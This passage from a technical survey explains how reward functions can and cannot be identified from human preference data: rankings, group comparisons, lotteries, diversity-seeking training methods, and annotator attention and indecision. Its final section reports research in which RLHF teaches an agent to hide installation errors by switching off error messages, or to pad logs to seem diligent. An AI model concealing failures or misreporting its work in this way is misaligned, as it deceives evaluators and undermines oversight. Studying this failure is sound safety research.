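| Best of three: A, B, C | 63%, 27%, 10% | 56%, 29%, 15% |

The averages have the same order in both populations, as they must when disagreement is symmetric, but the gaps between them differ in size. A gamble that gives A 60% of the time and C otherwise is better on average than B in the first population (0.6 against 0.5) but worse in the second (0.9 against 1). Pairwise data can't show whether the gamble or B is better, but the three-way shares can, because they differ between the populations.

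### How three-way choices recover the correlations

The best-of-three shares add two independent numbers to the three pairwise probabilities, since the shares must sum to 100%. That gives five numbers for four unknowns. The shares from a single set of three options are not enough alone, so the learner must either combine them with the pairwise probabilities or ask people to rank all three options.

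Having enough numbers doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that there is one. For three options, the proof goes as follows:

1. Calculate the probability of each of the six possible rankings. For example, people who prefer B to C either rank B first or rank the options A, B, C. Subtracting B's best-of-three share from the probability of B over C therefore gives the probability of A, B, C.
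2. Subtract each person's average utility from their three utilities. This changes no choices, and it lets a point on a flat plane represent each person. Three lines through the origin, one for each pair, divide the plane into six slices, one for each ranking.
3. Stretch the plane so that the cloud of points becomes round. The stretch is unknown, so the angles between the lines are now unknown too.
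4. Use the pairwise probabilities to find how far the centre of the cloud is from each line. The further it lies to one side, the larger the majority for that option.
5. Use the ranking probabilities to find the angles. Once the distances from the centre to two lines are fixed, the share of people in the wedge between them always increases as the wedge gets wider, so only one angle fits.
6. Work out the spreads. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the three spreads are the sides of a triangle. The learner knows the triangle's angles, which determine its shape. Its size is the scale that no choice can reveal.

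Pairwise data are enough for step 4 but not for step 5. In the table, the correlation between the A–B gap and the B–C gap is −0.5 in the first population and about −0.69 in the second, so the two populations have different angles but the same distances.

For more than three options, the learner solves each set of three separately and then puts the results on a common scale. For example, the sets A, B, C and A, B, D both give a spread for the gap between A and B, so the learner rescales one set until the two spreads match. All four options are then on the same scale, and the learner can repeat this step to add the remaining options.

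Cherapanamjeri and colleagues describe their results as the first identifiability guarantees for this model, but psychologists had already studied closely related questions. Tsai (2000), in *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models*, points out that different covariance structures can be equivalent even for ranking data. The new theorem doesn't remove this kind of ambiguity. If a good mood raises a person's utility for every option equally, it increases all the covariances but changes no choices, so three-way answers reveal only how the gaps between utilities vary.

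### How many answers this takes

With finite data, the method needs every ranking of every three options to occur with at least some probability γ. If one option is so bad that nobody ranks it first, the data contain too little information about how its utility varies.

To estimate every average and covariance to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, it is enough to collect

N = C n² ε⁻² γ⁻²⁴ log(n/δ) log⁶(n/(γε))

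rankings of three options, where C is a constant. A separate theorem gives a lower limit. Every pair of options must appear together in at least order 1/ε² questions, and each question covers only three pairs, so no method can succeed with fewer than order n²/ε² answers. The algorithm is therefore close to the best possible in its dependence on n and ε. Its data requirement grows with n² rather than n³ because it doesn't ask about every set of three. With 100 options there are 161,700 such sets, but the algorithm uses fewer than 10,000, chosen so that a short chain of overlapping sets connects any two pairs.

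The dependence on γ is much worse. Halving the probability of the rarest ranking multiplies the bound by about 17 million. Even in the best case, when all six rankings are equally likely, γ⁻²⁴ is about 5 × 10¹⁸. The lower limit has no such factor, so the number of answers actually needed may be far smaller. The theorem shows how the amount of data grows with the number of options, but a developer can't use it to decide how many answers to collect.

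The n² growth is also a serious problem for language models, where each answer to each prompt counts as a separate option. Sun and colleagues pointed out that fitting ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards takes on the order of n log n comparisons. In practice, learning correlations for a large collection of answers would require a model that predicts the correlations from features of the text, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

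A program can still fit the correlated model to pairwise data and estimate correlations, but in Cherapanamjeri and colleagues' simulations the estimates depended partly on the program's starting values.

### When a ranking adds nothing to its pairs

However, if a person is consistent and makes no errors, their ranking and their answers to all the pairs determine each other, so a three-way question adds no information to a complete set of pairwise answers. *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (Thurstone, 1931) points out that one person's ranking of four items is equivalent to six pairwise judgements.

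Suppose half the people always rank three answers A, B, C and the other half always rank them C, B, A. If their pairwise choices are recorded anonymously, every pair splits evenly. But if each person compares all three pairs and the developer keeps each person's choices together, the developer can see the two rankings. Asking for a ranking directly would reveal nothing more. The three-way question helps because it automatically keeps several judgements by the same person together. Even someone who only picks A as the best of three reports two judgements at once, A over B and A over C.

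Errors in people's answers make little difference if each person has a stable reward, because under the Plackett–Luce model a person's rankings still add no information beyond their pairwise probabilities. For a mixed population, linked pairs, where the same person answers both questions, can replace three-way questions. If each person in the first table of this section compares A with B and then A with C, 34% choose A both times, compared with 25% if everyone is indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that a single person's choice probabilities determine their whole preference vector if the pairs are varied enough. But this requires at least as many different pairs as there are features, which is unrealistic for a large reward model.

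The timing of the judgements can also matter. If someone prefers both terse answers on busy days and neither on quiet days, comparisons made on different days won't show that their utilities rise and fall together. A three-way question will, because the person judges all the options in the same mood.

Some developers already collect rankings but then split them into anonymous pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. When people disagree, splitting the rankings loses the information they added. Developers could keep that information without asking annotators any more questions, by storing each ranking whole and fitting a model that allows people to differ.

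## The case for comparing whole groups of outputs

When a person ranks outputs without error, we learn only their order, however many there are. Comparing groups of outputs can reveal more. If the person values a group by adding up the values of its members, the comparisons show how far apart those values are. The person may also care about a property of the group itself, such as its variety, which comparisons of single outputs can't show.

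### Finding magnitudes with mixed groups

In the earlier game, where winning is worth 1, playing safe 0 and losing either −10 or −0.5, comparisons of single outcomes couldn't separate the two versions. Asking whether one win and one loss together are better than two safe results does separate them. The win and loss total −9 if the loss is serious and +0.5 if it is minor, while the two safe results total 0.

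The person prefers a mixed group of wins and losses to an equally large group of safe results whenever the mixed group's total reward is above zero. Changing the number of wins per loss therefore narrows down the size of the loss.

| Mixed group | Total if losing is worth −10 | Total if losing is worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 win, 3 losses | −29 | −0.5 |
| 1 win, 1 loss | −9 | +0.5 |
| 9 wins, 1 loss | −1 | +8.5 |
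| 11 wins, 1 loss | +1 | +10.5 |

Someone who rejects nine wins with one loss but accepts eleven wins with one loss must think a loss is between 9 and 11 times as bad as a win is good. Someone who accepts two wins with three losses but rejects two wins with five losses must think a loss is between 0.4 and 0.67 times as bad as a win is good. The learner needs to ask few questions, because it can double the number of wins until the person accepts and then keep halving the remaining range.

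The groups may have to be large, though. With at most four outputs in a group, the highest ratio is three wins to one loss, so losses of −10 and −100 can't be distinguished. Lotteries don't have this limit because their probabilities can take any value. For example, the break-even chance of winning rises from 91% to 99% when the loss changes from −10 to −100.

Groups can also span several prompts. In the example of strategies for answering three queries, strategy C came second on every query, both when its answers were nearly as good as the best and when they were barely useful. A person who compared all three of C's answers with all three of A's would choose C in the first case (2.4 against 2) and A in the second (0.3 against 2). Whitfill and Slocum used this kind of judgement when they asked labellers which of two models was better overall, but their models differed on only three prompts,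 and nobody could compare two models this way across thousands.

### What comparisons of lotteries determine

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the general result behind this method. As *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) summarises the theorem, a person whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions acts as if each outcome had a number, its utility, and always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The conditions are:

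- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mix of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains this with a biased coin. If heads leads to the same lottery in both cases, only what follows tails should matter.

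*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof. To calculate the utilities, we can set the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. For any other outcome, we find the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the person likes exactly as much. The outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Playing safe has a utility of 0.91 in the game with the serious loss and 0.33 in the game with the minor one.

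The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, so utilities are fixed only up to an added constant and a positive scale factor. Skalse and colleagues show that when people compare lotteries over whole trajectories, their comparisons determine an agent's reward except for its scale, potential shaping with the same potential at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable transitions. Error-free comparisons of single trajectories always leave these undetermined too. None of them changes the best policy in the environment where people made the comparisons.

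This way of finding magnitudes doesn't require a known noise curve, so it avoids the main weakness of inferring them from error rates. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people's choices between risky options are consistent only about 75–85% of the time. But if people choose the better lottery more than half the time, asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer shows which lottery is better. The errors can follow any curve, even a different one for each question. The method is slow near the break-even point, where choices are close to a coin toss.

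Chen and Liu use the errors as well. They add Gumbel noise to each lottery's expected utility, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula again, and estimate the utilities and the amount of noise together. They also require that more money is never worse and that each extra unit is worth no more than the last. In tests with a simulated investor, adding these requirements gave better results than using the choices alone.

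### Judges who don't add up the members

The method assumes that the person values a group by its total or its average. Both give the same ranking when the groups are the same size, but they can differ when the sizes differ. For example, if a win is worth 1 and a safe result is worth 0, a win alone and a win plus a safe result have the same total, but their averages are 1 and 0.5.

Someone who judges a group by its worst member will reject any group that contains a loss, however many wins it also contains, in both versions of the game. Their answers show only that losing is worse than playing safe, which single comparisons already showed. Someone who judges a group by its best member will accept every mixed group, so their answers are just as uninformative.

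Risk aversion causes a less obvious problem. Suppose winning pays a dollar, losing costs 50 cents, and a person's utility for *x* dollars is 1 − exp(−2x). Winning has a utility of 0.86 and losing has a utility of −1.72. This person refuses to gamble unless the chance of winning is above 67%, although the gamble breaks even in dollars at 33%. A learner that ignores risk aversion will estimate that the loss is twice as large as the win, when in dollars it is half as large. More questions about lotteries won't expose the error, because the person's choices meet all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

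Whether it is an error depends on what the reward is for. An agent that gambles on this person's behalf should use 0.86 and −1.72, because it will then refuse the gambles the person would refuse. A developer who wants to maximise average earnings, or the number of patients cured, should not use those values.

Risk aversion matters only if the group represents a gamble. If the person gets both the win and the loss, they gain 50 cents for sure, and even someone who hates risk will accept. An annotator therefore needs to know whether the user will receive every output in the group or one of them at random.

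### Preferences about the set itself

Someone who asks for a random digit has no reason to prefer 3 to 5, but they do prefer a generator that produces all ten digits equally often to one that always produces 3.

Language models are bad at sampling from a requested distribution. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 10 answered 7 in 97% of 200 attempts. Asked for a number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of attempts, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts. Training models to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compared 15 models before and after such training, and the answers of all 15 became less uniform.

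Pairwise comparisons can't fix this. If people choose 3 over 5 half the time, and likewise for every other pair, all the numbers get the same reward. A formula in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) implies that training with a penalty for drifting from the original model then leaves its probabilities unchanged, so a model that answers 7 in 97% of cases will keep doing so. Without the penalty, even a slight preference removes all variety. In an example from *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), people like two answers almost equally, but maximising the reward produces the slightly better one every time.

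Suppose people prefer the pair {3, 5} to both {3, 3} and {5, 5}. If a group's reward is the average of its members' rewards, the first preference requires 5 to have a higher reward than 3, and the second requires the opposite. No reward for single outputs fits both preferences, so collecting more comparisons would not help find one.

The same is true of whole generators. A uniform generator's expected reward is the average of the ten digits' rewards. At least one digit has a reward no lower than that average, so a generator that always produces that digit does at least as well. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves more generally that some policy that always gives the same output achieves the maximum. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "set reinforcement learning" only for goals that no function of a single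 output can reproduce. A goal that averages the rewards of a set's members doesn't qualify, because it reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A wish for random digits also violates the independence condition. Always getting 3 and always getting 5 are equally good, so an even mix should be equally good, but people prefer the mix. The two arguments for comparing groups therefore rest on incompatible assumptions. To measure magnitudes, the learner must assume that a group is worth the average of its members, which is false when people prefer variety. If someone prefers a win and a loss to two safe results, the loss may be small, or they may just like variety.

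The learner can instead give a reward to each group as a whole. For example, a pair of digits could have a reward of 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. A uniform generator then has an expected reward of 0.9, higher than any other generator's. The model that outputs 7 in 97% of its samples would get only 0.06. But there are many more groups than outputs. Ten digits form 55 possible pairs and 2,002 possible groups of five, so a learner would need a formula or neural network to predict a group's reward from its members.

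A developer can still produce a uniform generator using rewards for single outputs, by cancelling the original model's bias. With β = 1, the reward for 7 would have to be about 5.7 lower than the reward for each other number. Under Bradley–Terry, this implies that people would choose the other number in 99.7% of comparisons with 7, but they actually choose it in half. Such a reward doesn't describe what people prefer, and it only corrects the bias of one particular model.

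### Multi-sample preference optimization

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, extend DPO to groups. A model draws the outputs in a group independently, so the group's implicit reward is the sum of its members' implicit rewards. Wang, Zhao and colleagues divide the sum by the number of members so that larger groups don't count for more. If people prefer group G₁ to group G₂, the loss is

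−log σ(β × [average over G₁ of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − average over G₂ of the same quantity])

where σ is the logistic function. They call this method mDPO. A second version, mIPO, pushes the gap between the two averages towards a fixed target, so that training doesn't keep widening it.

A group's reward is still an average, so this formula can't represent a preference for {3, 5} over both {3, 3} and {5, 5}. mDPO makes outputs more likely if they are more common in the preferred groups than in the rejected ones. If the rejected groups contain too many 7s, the model learns to output 7 less often. In effect, mDPO learns the kind of correcting reward described above, and it needs rejected groups that share the model's bias.

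Ordinary DPO can therefore learn some of the same correction. If a developer draws one number at random from each group, the first training step changes the model in the same direction on average as comparing whole groups would, but with more noise. Results from Wang, Zhao and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained Llama 3-8B on about 3,000 pairs of groups of numbers, preferring uniform groups to non-uniform ones. On each of 100 test prompts, the model whose numbers were more evenly spread won. DPO beat the baseline model on 99% of prompts, mDPO beat DPO on 80%, and mIPO beat its single-output version on 95%. All four methods also included a term that trained the model to imitate the preferred numbers, which is another reason they all improved.

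A second experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make portraits of people in various occupations. Each preferred group had six images, one of a man and one of a woman from each of three racial categories, and the rejected images came from the original generator. The table gives the Simpson index, the chance that two randomly drawn images belong to different categories. Perfect balance would give 0.5 for gender and 0.67 for race.

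| | Original | Imitation of preferred images | Then DPO | Then mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.110 | 0.318 | 0.283 | 0.353 |
| Race | 0.124 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.516 |

Imitation alone produced most of the improvement. Adding mDPO increased the balance a little more, whereas adding DPO slightly reduced it.

In a third experiment, the preferred groups were stories that a model wrote in five specified genres, and the rejected groups were stories from an older model that received no genre instructions. Training on groups of five produced a more even spread of genres than training on single stories. For mDPO, it also raised the average quality score, as judged by GPT-4o, from 10.6 to 11.5 out of 14.

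Groups can help even when nobody cares about variety, because averaging reduces errors in the labels. Suppose a developer labels every answer from a large model as better than every answer from a small one, and these labels are right for 60% of single pairs. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the average of five answers from the large model is better than the average of five from the small one 71% of the time. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that groups did better than single answers with labels of this kind. When GPT-4o labelled the answers directly, groups had no advantage.

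In each of these experiments, either the researchers decided which group was better as they built the groups, or GPT-4o judged. No person compared two groups, so the experiments tested how to train on group preferences but did not test whether annotators can supply them.

### Later methods that reward variety

Some later methods compare sets without learning any preference about sets. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, split the answers to a prompt into those that score above the average on a reward model and those that don't, then train the language model to favour the first set. They assign each answer a strength and model the chance of preferring a set as its share of the total strength of all the answers. A preference for {3, 5} over both {3, 3} and {5, 5} contradicts this formula too.

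Hamid and colleagues reward the set as a whole, multiplying the average reward of its members by a measure of their diversity. Every member receives the same training signal, so an unusual attempt gets credit for making the set more varied even if it fails. They trained agents on sets of four attempts at tasks in simple simulated worlds. The agents learned to solve a wider range of tasks, and the benefit was especially large when they had several tries.

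Other researchers assign credit differently. *SetPO* (2026) gives each output a bonus for how much it adds to the diversity of its set. *Pushing Biomolecular Utility-Diversity Frontiers with Supergroup Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the diversity of a group of candidate molecules with that of other groups generated under the same conditions. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each answer several rewards, such as scores for different qualities, and draws many random weightings of them. A set does well if it contains a good answer for each weighting, so it must include answers with different strengths. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the usual pairwise training but chooses the pairs by diversity as well as reward, rejecting the least diverse of the low-scoring answers.

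In these methods, the developer decides how to measure diversity and how much to reward it. That is reasonable for random digits, where the ideal is clear. For stories or advice, people may want less variety than a formula rewards, and for a factual question they probably want the same answer every time. Asking people to compare sets of outputs could show how much variety they want, but such comparisons are hard to make. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four annotators judged diversity from only three outputs per method. The researchers chose prompts with shorter outputs because annotators struggled to remember the details of long ones.

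### Groups that make a difference easier to see

Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) use groups for a more practical reason in *Promptable Behaviors*. They trained a simulated robot to look for objects in houses while balancing five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. A user's preference is a set of weights on these objectives. The robot can follow any weights without more training, so the learner only has to find the user's weights.

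Comparing a single pair of trajectories may reveal little about the weights, because a careful robot and a hasty one can behave alike in an easy house. Hwang and colleagues instead show the user two groups of trajectories, generated with one set of weights per group. If one group is consistently careful and the other consistently quick, the user can see the difference more easily. Each answer rules out a region of possible weights.

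The theoretical analysis treats a group answer as a vote over matched pairs of trajectories, in which the winning group needs a two-thirds majority. Under its assumptions, even if a person is wrong about a single pair up to a third of the time, the chance of choosing the wrong group is at most 5% with five trajectories per group. In this model, the separate pairwise answers would contain all the information in a group answer, so the benefit is that the person answers one question instead of five.

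They tested the method on five scenarios, such as searching at midnight without waking a child. Similarity in the table is the cosine similarity between the learned weights and weights that experts chose, and equals 1 if their proportions match. The win rate is how often people who read a scenario chose the trajectory made for it over one made for a different scenario, so guessing would score 50%.

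| Comparison | Answers | Trajectories shown | Similarity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trajectories | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |

Hwang and colleagues describe groups of two as 17.8% more effective than single trajectories, a relative figure that corresponds to a difference of 9.8 percentage points. Users saw the same number of trajectories in each case, so the groups did better with fewer answers. Single comparisons needed 500 answers to reach a similarity of 0.897, which suggests that they provide the necessary information, but slowly.

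Some of the gap may come from how the researchers fitted the weights, because they used different procedures for groups and single pairs. The weights learned from single pairs had a concentration score of 0.800 at every sample size from 10 to 500 answers. An ordinary Gini index has that value when one of five objectives gets all the weight, so the pairwise procedure probably gave no weight to the other four, however much data it had. The weights can also be learned from little user input without group comparisons. When ChatGPT estimated them from a short written description of what the user wanted, the win rate was 60.0%, slightly higher than with groups of five.

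## The case that answers do not report the reward

Rankings and group comparisons collect more answers from the same people, but those answers help only if the learner's model captures how they depend on the reward. An annotator may miss the important difference between two outputs, or may have no preference and pick one because the interface requires a choice. Quite different rewards can then produce the same choice probabilities, so knowing those probabilities exactly would not identify the reward. The earlier proposal that people judge an agent's behaviour by regret also changed how answers depend on the reward, but it used one formula for every question. In the accounts below, that dependence can vary or answers can lose information about the reward.

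### Attention and defaults

Suppose two answers to a medical question are equally fluent, but one recommends a dangerous dose. Annotators who check the dose will strongly prefer the other answer, while annotators who skim will split about evenly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split means the two answers are equally good.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* replaces the model with a formula in which a pair can be hard to judge either because the rewards are close or because the difference is hard to see:

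log odds of choosing *a* over *b* = η + β × (r(a) − r(b))

Here r is the reward a person would give each output after considering everything relevant. Attention, β, measures how strongly the reward gap affects the choice, and is zero if the person notices nothing relevant. The default, η, is a tendency to choose one output for other reasons, such as its format or its position on the screen. Both β and η can differ from pair to pair. Bradley–Terry is the special case in which β is always 1 and η is always 0.

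If people choose *a* over *b* 60% of the time, the log odds are 0.41. All of these explanations fit:

| Reward gap | Attention | Default | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 4.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

In the last row *b* is the better output, although most people choose *a*.

Proposition 3 of the paper extends this to complete pairwise data on any number of outputs. For any reward and any attention levels, setting each pair's default to the observed log odds minus attention times the reward gap fits every choice probability. The data therefore cannot rule out any reward, even one that reverses the true order.

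The odds test may not detect the problem. Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but people favour longer answers, and C is the longest and A the shortest. The default adds 2 to the log odds of B over A, 2 to those of C over B, and 4 to those of C over A. With attention of 1, the log odds become 1, 1 and 2, as if the rewards of A, B and C were 0, 1 and 2. The odds multiply correctly and Bradley–Terry fits perfectly, but the learner gets the order backwards. Asking for the best of three won't help if length adds the same bonus in larger sets, because the Plackett–Luce formula then depends only on the sum of each answer's reward and bonus.

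The second half of Proposition 3 covers the case without defaults. The data then show order but not magnitude, as in Kallus's model, where the noise can differ from pair to pair. Comparisons of groups can still narrow down the magnitudes if people value a group by adding up the values of its members. But if defaults are unrestricted, group comparisons don't help the learner, because each group question also has an unknown default.

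Uneven attention can also make the standard fit rank options wrongly even when most people choose the better option in every pair. Suppose the rewards are again 2, 1 and 0 and there are no defaults, but attention is 0.2 for A against B, 0.1 for A against C and 1 for B against C. People choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% and B over C 73%. B has the highest total win rate, so the fitted reward ranks B first, although A has the highest true reward and beats both of the others.

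The paper recommends recording response times and using tools that help annotators notice differences they would otherwise miss. Collecting more answers is a poor substitute for such tools, because halving attention roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to tell which of two similar outputs is better, even when the learner knows the level of attention and there is no default.

Some evidence for both comes from an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true gap each time, and the same gap affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others'. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps, so it carried information about the size of the gap that a single choice almost entirely lacked. Each extra second spent looking at one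 bar was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one step of real quality. This may not reflect a default, since people may look longer at the bar they are about to choose. Response times are also easier to interpret here than for long texts, where a quick answer might mean a large difference or a careless reader.

### Forced answers

Some of the people behind an even split may have no preference at all. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, ask what a learner can find out about such people if the interface always demands a choice. They assume that someone with no preference in effect tosses a fair coin. Three very different populations then look the same:

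| Population | Choose *a* | Give the same answer when asked again | Abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it keeps changing | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer *a*, half always prefer *b* | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Uneven splits are ambiguous too. If 70% of people choose *a*, as many as 60% of people could be answering by coin toss. Half of them, or 30% of people, would choose *a* by chance, and the remaining 40% would all prefer *a*, bringing the total to 70%.

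Asking people the same question more than once reveals lasting disagreement, as it did when Shirali and colleagues used repeated questions to correct DPO. But people with changing preferences and people with no preference repeat their answers equally often, so repeated questions can't tell these two populations apart. Letting people abstain can distinguish them, but it can't separate changing preferences from lasting disagreement. A learner needs both kinds of data to tell all three populations apart.

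Averaging makes sense for random variation, while a lasting split is a reason to serve people differently. If people have no preference, the developer might ask a better question or leave the pair out. Saravanan and colleagues tested whether a program could choose the right response in simulations with 512 ordinary answers per question. With forced anonymous answers, it did little better than guessing. It reliably identified all three situations only when questions were repeated and respondents could abstain. Reward datasets often have one answer per question, so a developer could realistically run this check only on a sample.

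A question with three options would reveal some lasting splits, as in the earlier example of people with opposite preferences. But it wouldn't distinguish the first population from the third, because both would choose each option a third of the time. A different kind of answer would help here.

Both remedies depend on how people behave. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a passing whim look like a lasting preference. People with no preference may favour whichever output they see first, and in that case forced choices don't even show which output people prefer on balance. An abstention justifies giving two outputs equal rewards only if it means that they are equally good, but it can also mean that the person can't tell or refuses to judge.

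### Priorities that depend on other cases

One person with settled views can also give answers that do not reveal what they want. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) consider someone with several priorities for how an automated system should make decisions. Some of these priorities concern the system's decisions as a whole, such as ensuring that nobody ends up with too little (egalitarianism), that each group gets a certain share (proportionality), or that similar cases are decided alike (equal treatment). A pairwise question usually covers one case and does not specify what the system decides in the others.

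Suppose a system has two equally useful goods to give to Dana and Erik, and an egalitarian wants each of them to get one. When asked who should get the first good, the egalitarian would choose Dana if Erik will get the second, and Erik if Dana will. The egalitarian isn't told who will get the second, so the two considerations cancel exactly. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority always cancels like this, the person's answers are the same as if they didn't have it, apart from the overall level of noise. The learner therefore can't tell whether the person gives that priority no weight or nearly all the weight.

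The loss can be large. Suppose the person gives equality 90% of the weight and helping family 10%, and Dana is their sister. Splitting the goods satisfies equality fully and the family priority halfway, for a score of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Giving both goods to Dana scores only 0.10. But only the family priority affects the answers, so the learner infers that Dana should get everything.

Other priorities affect the answers in ways that the learner misreads. Suppose the person is dividing two goods and wants Dana to get 55% and Erik 45%. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences from these shares, so an even split is best, with a penalty of 0.005. If Erik will get the second good, giving Dana the first instead of Erik reduces the penalty by 0.6. If Dana will get the second, giving her the first raises the penalty by 0.4. Someone who averages these two effects will choose Dana for the first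 good, and likewise for the second. A learner that treats each case separately can fit these answers perfectly by giving Dana both goods, for a penalty of 0.405.

A larger comparison solves the problem in this small example. If the developer asks whether Dana should get both goods or Dana and Erik should get one each, the egalitarian will choose one each, just as people who want random digits will choose a varied set. The developer could also say that Erik will get the second good and then ask about the first. The theorem assumes that people weigh every possibility for the other cases evenly, so it doesn't cover questions that specify what happens in those cases.

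Neither approach is practical for a system that makes thousands of decisions. Flanigan and Si instead propose asking people to describe their priorities in words, translating the descriptions into formulas, and using comparisons to learn the weights. This could correct the misreading of proportionality, but the developer would also have to ask other kinds of questions to recover the weight of a priority that always cancels. Flanigan and Si leave developing and testing the method to future work.

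### Conflict and indecision

Priorities can also conflict within one case. In a study of kidney allocation, participants had to choose between a patient who would live ten more years and had a dependent, and a patient who would live twenty more years and had none. One participant said they wouldn't sleep well after deciding. Flanigan and Si analysed interviews with 20 participants, each of whom had talked through three such choices, and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18. They distinguish conflict, where there are strong reasons on both sides, from indifference, where there are hardly any reasons on either. Under Bradley–Terry, an even split implies equal rewards in both cases.

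They simulated what can happen when undecided people have to answer. A learner estimated the weights that a simulated person gave to five patient features. It assumed that the person always followed the Bradley–Terry model, but the person did so only when not undecided. The losses below are percentages of the difference in value between the best and worst available choices.

| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
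|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that settles the question | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chooses the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights usually led to good decisions, but each habit left some cases in which the system chose badly.

In another set of simulations, people could say that they were undecided. These results are for a moderate level of indecision, and the error in the weights can be at most 2:

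| Learner | Error in weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from "undecided" answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forces answers, and people follow Bradley–Terry exactly | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Drops "undecided" answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

An "undecided" answer is informative because it shows that the priorities on each side nearly balance, or that none of them matters much to the choice. Having people say which of these was the reason made almost no difference. Dropping the undecided answers gave the worst results. This should concern developers because Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that people declined to compare.

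The comparison favours the "undecided" option in some ways. The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, whereas real annotators might use the option to avoid effort. The learner also chose its questions to be as informative as possible. Even so, forced answers that followed Bradley–Terry did better when people were undecided about nearly everything.

These simulations also left out priorities that depend on other cases. If people followed the assumed model, forced answers would therefore eventually identify the weights, and the extra option mainly speeds up learning. It helps identify the weights by avoiding answers produced by some unknown habit. More answer options don't always remove ambiguity. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) allows four possible answers to each comparison and still finds that different rewards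 can produce the same data.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An attentive and decisive evaluator can still lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an agent that installs software while a person sees only its log. The agent can turn off error messages, so if the log doesn't mention a program, the agent may have skipped it, or may have tried to install it and hidden the failure. If the person is too trusting, standard RLHF teaches the agent to hide its errors. In a second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the person is too suspicious of missing messages, training can teach the agent to produce long, unwanted logs to prove that it did the work.

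Part of the problem is that standard RLHF treats a judgement of the log as a judgement of what happened. Given the person's beliefs, a learner could correct this error but might still be unable to identify the reward. Lang and colleagues assume that people make Bradley–Terry choices using the total reward they expect, given what they have seen. Complete data then determine one average total reward for each log, taken over everything the person thinks might have happened.

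In the first example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages. Suppose the person thinks the two cases are equally likely.

| | Success with messages on | Success with messages off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible reward | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Another possible reward | 1 | 7 | 4 |

People would make the same choices under either reward, but an agent trained on the second would turn the messages off. Showing people what the agent did would help tell the two rewards apart. Ranking a hundred logs or comparing sets of logs wouldn't, because every judgement would depend on the same averages.

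Their theorem describes exactly what remains unknown. Two rewards fit the same data if their totals differ by a constant, or by a change that averages to zero for every possible observation under the person's beliefs. The change must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, and this condition sometimes removes the ambiguity. In their example of an agent that can write unnecessarily long logs, the only changes that would leave every answer the same can't be written as such a sum, so the comparisons determine the totals up to a constant.

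They tested the idea in four small simulations, giving the learner the person's exact beliefs. The learner found the best policy in three of them, while standard RLHF found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the data had left the reward ambiguous. Modeling the person corrects how each answer is interpreted, but it can't supply information missing from the answers.

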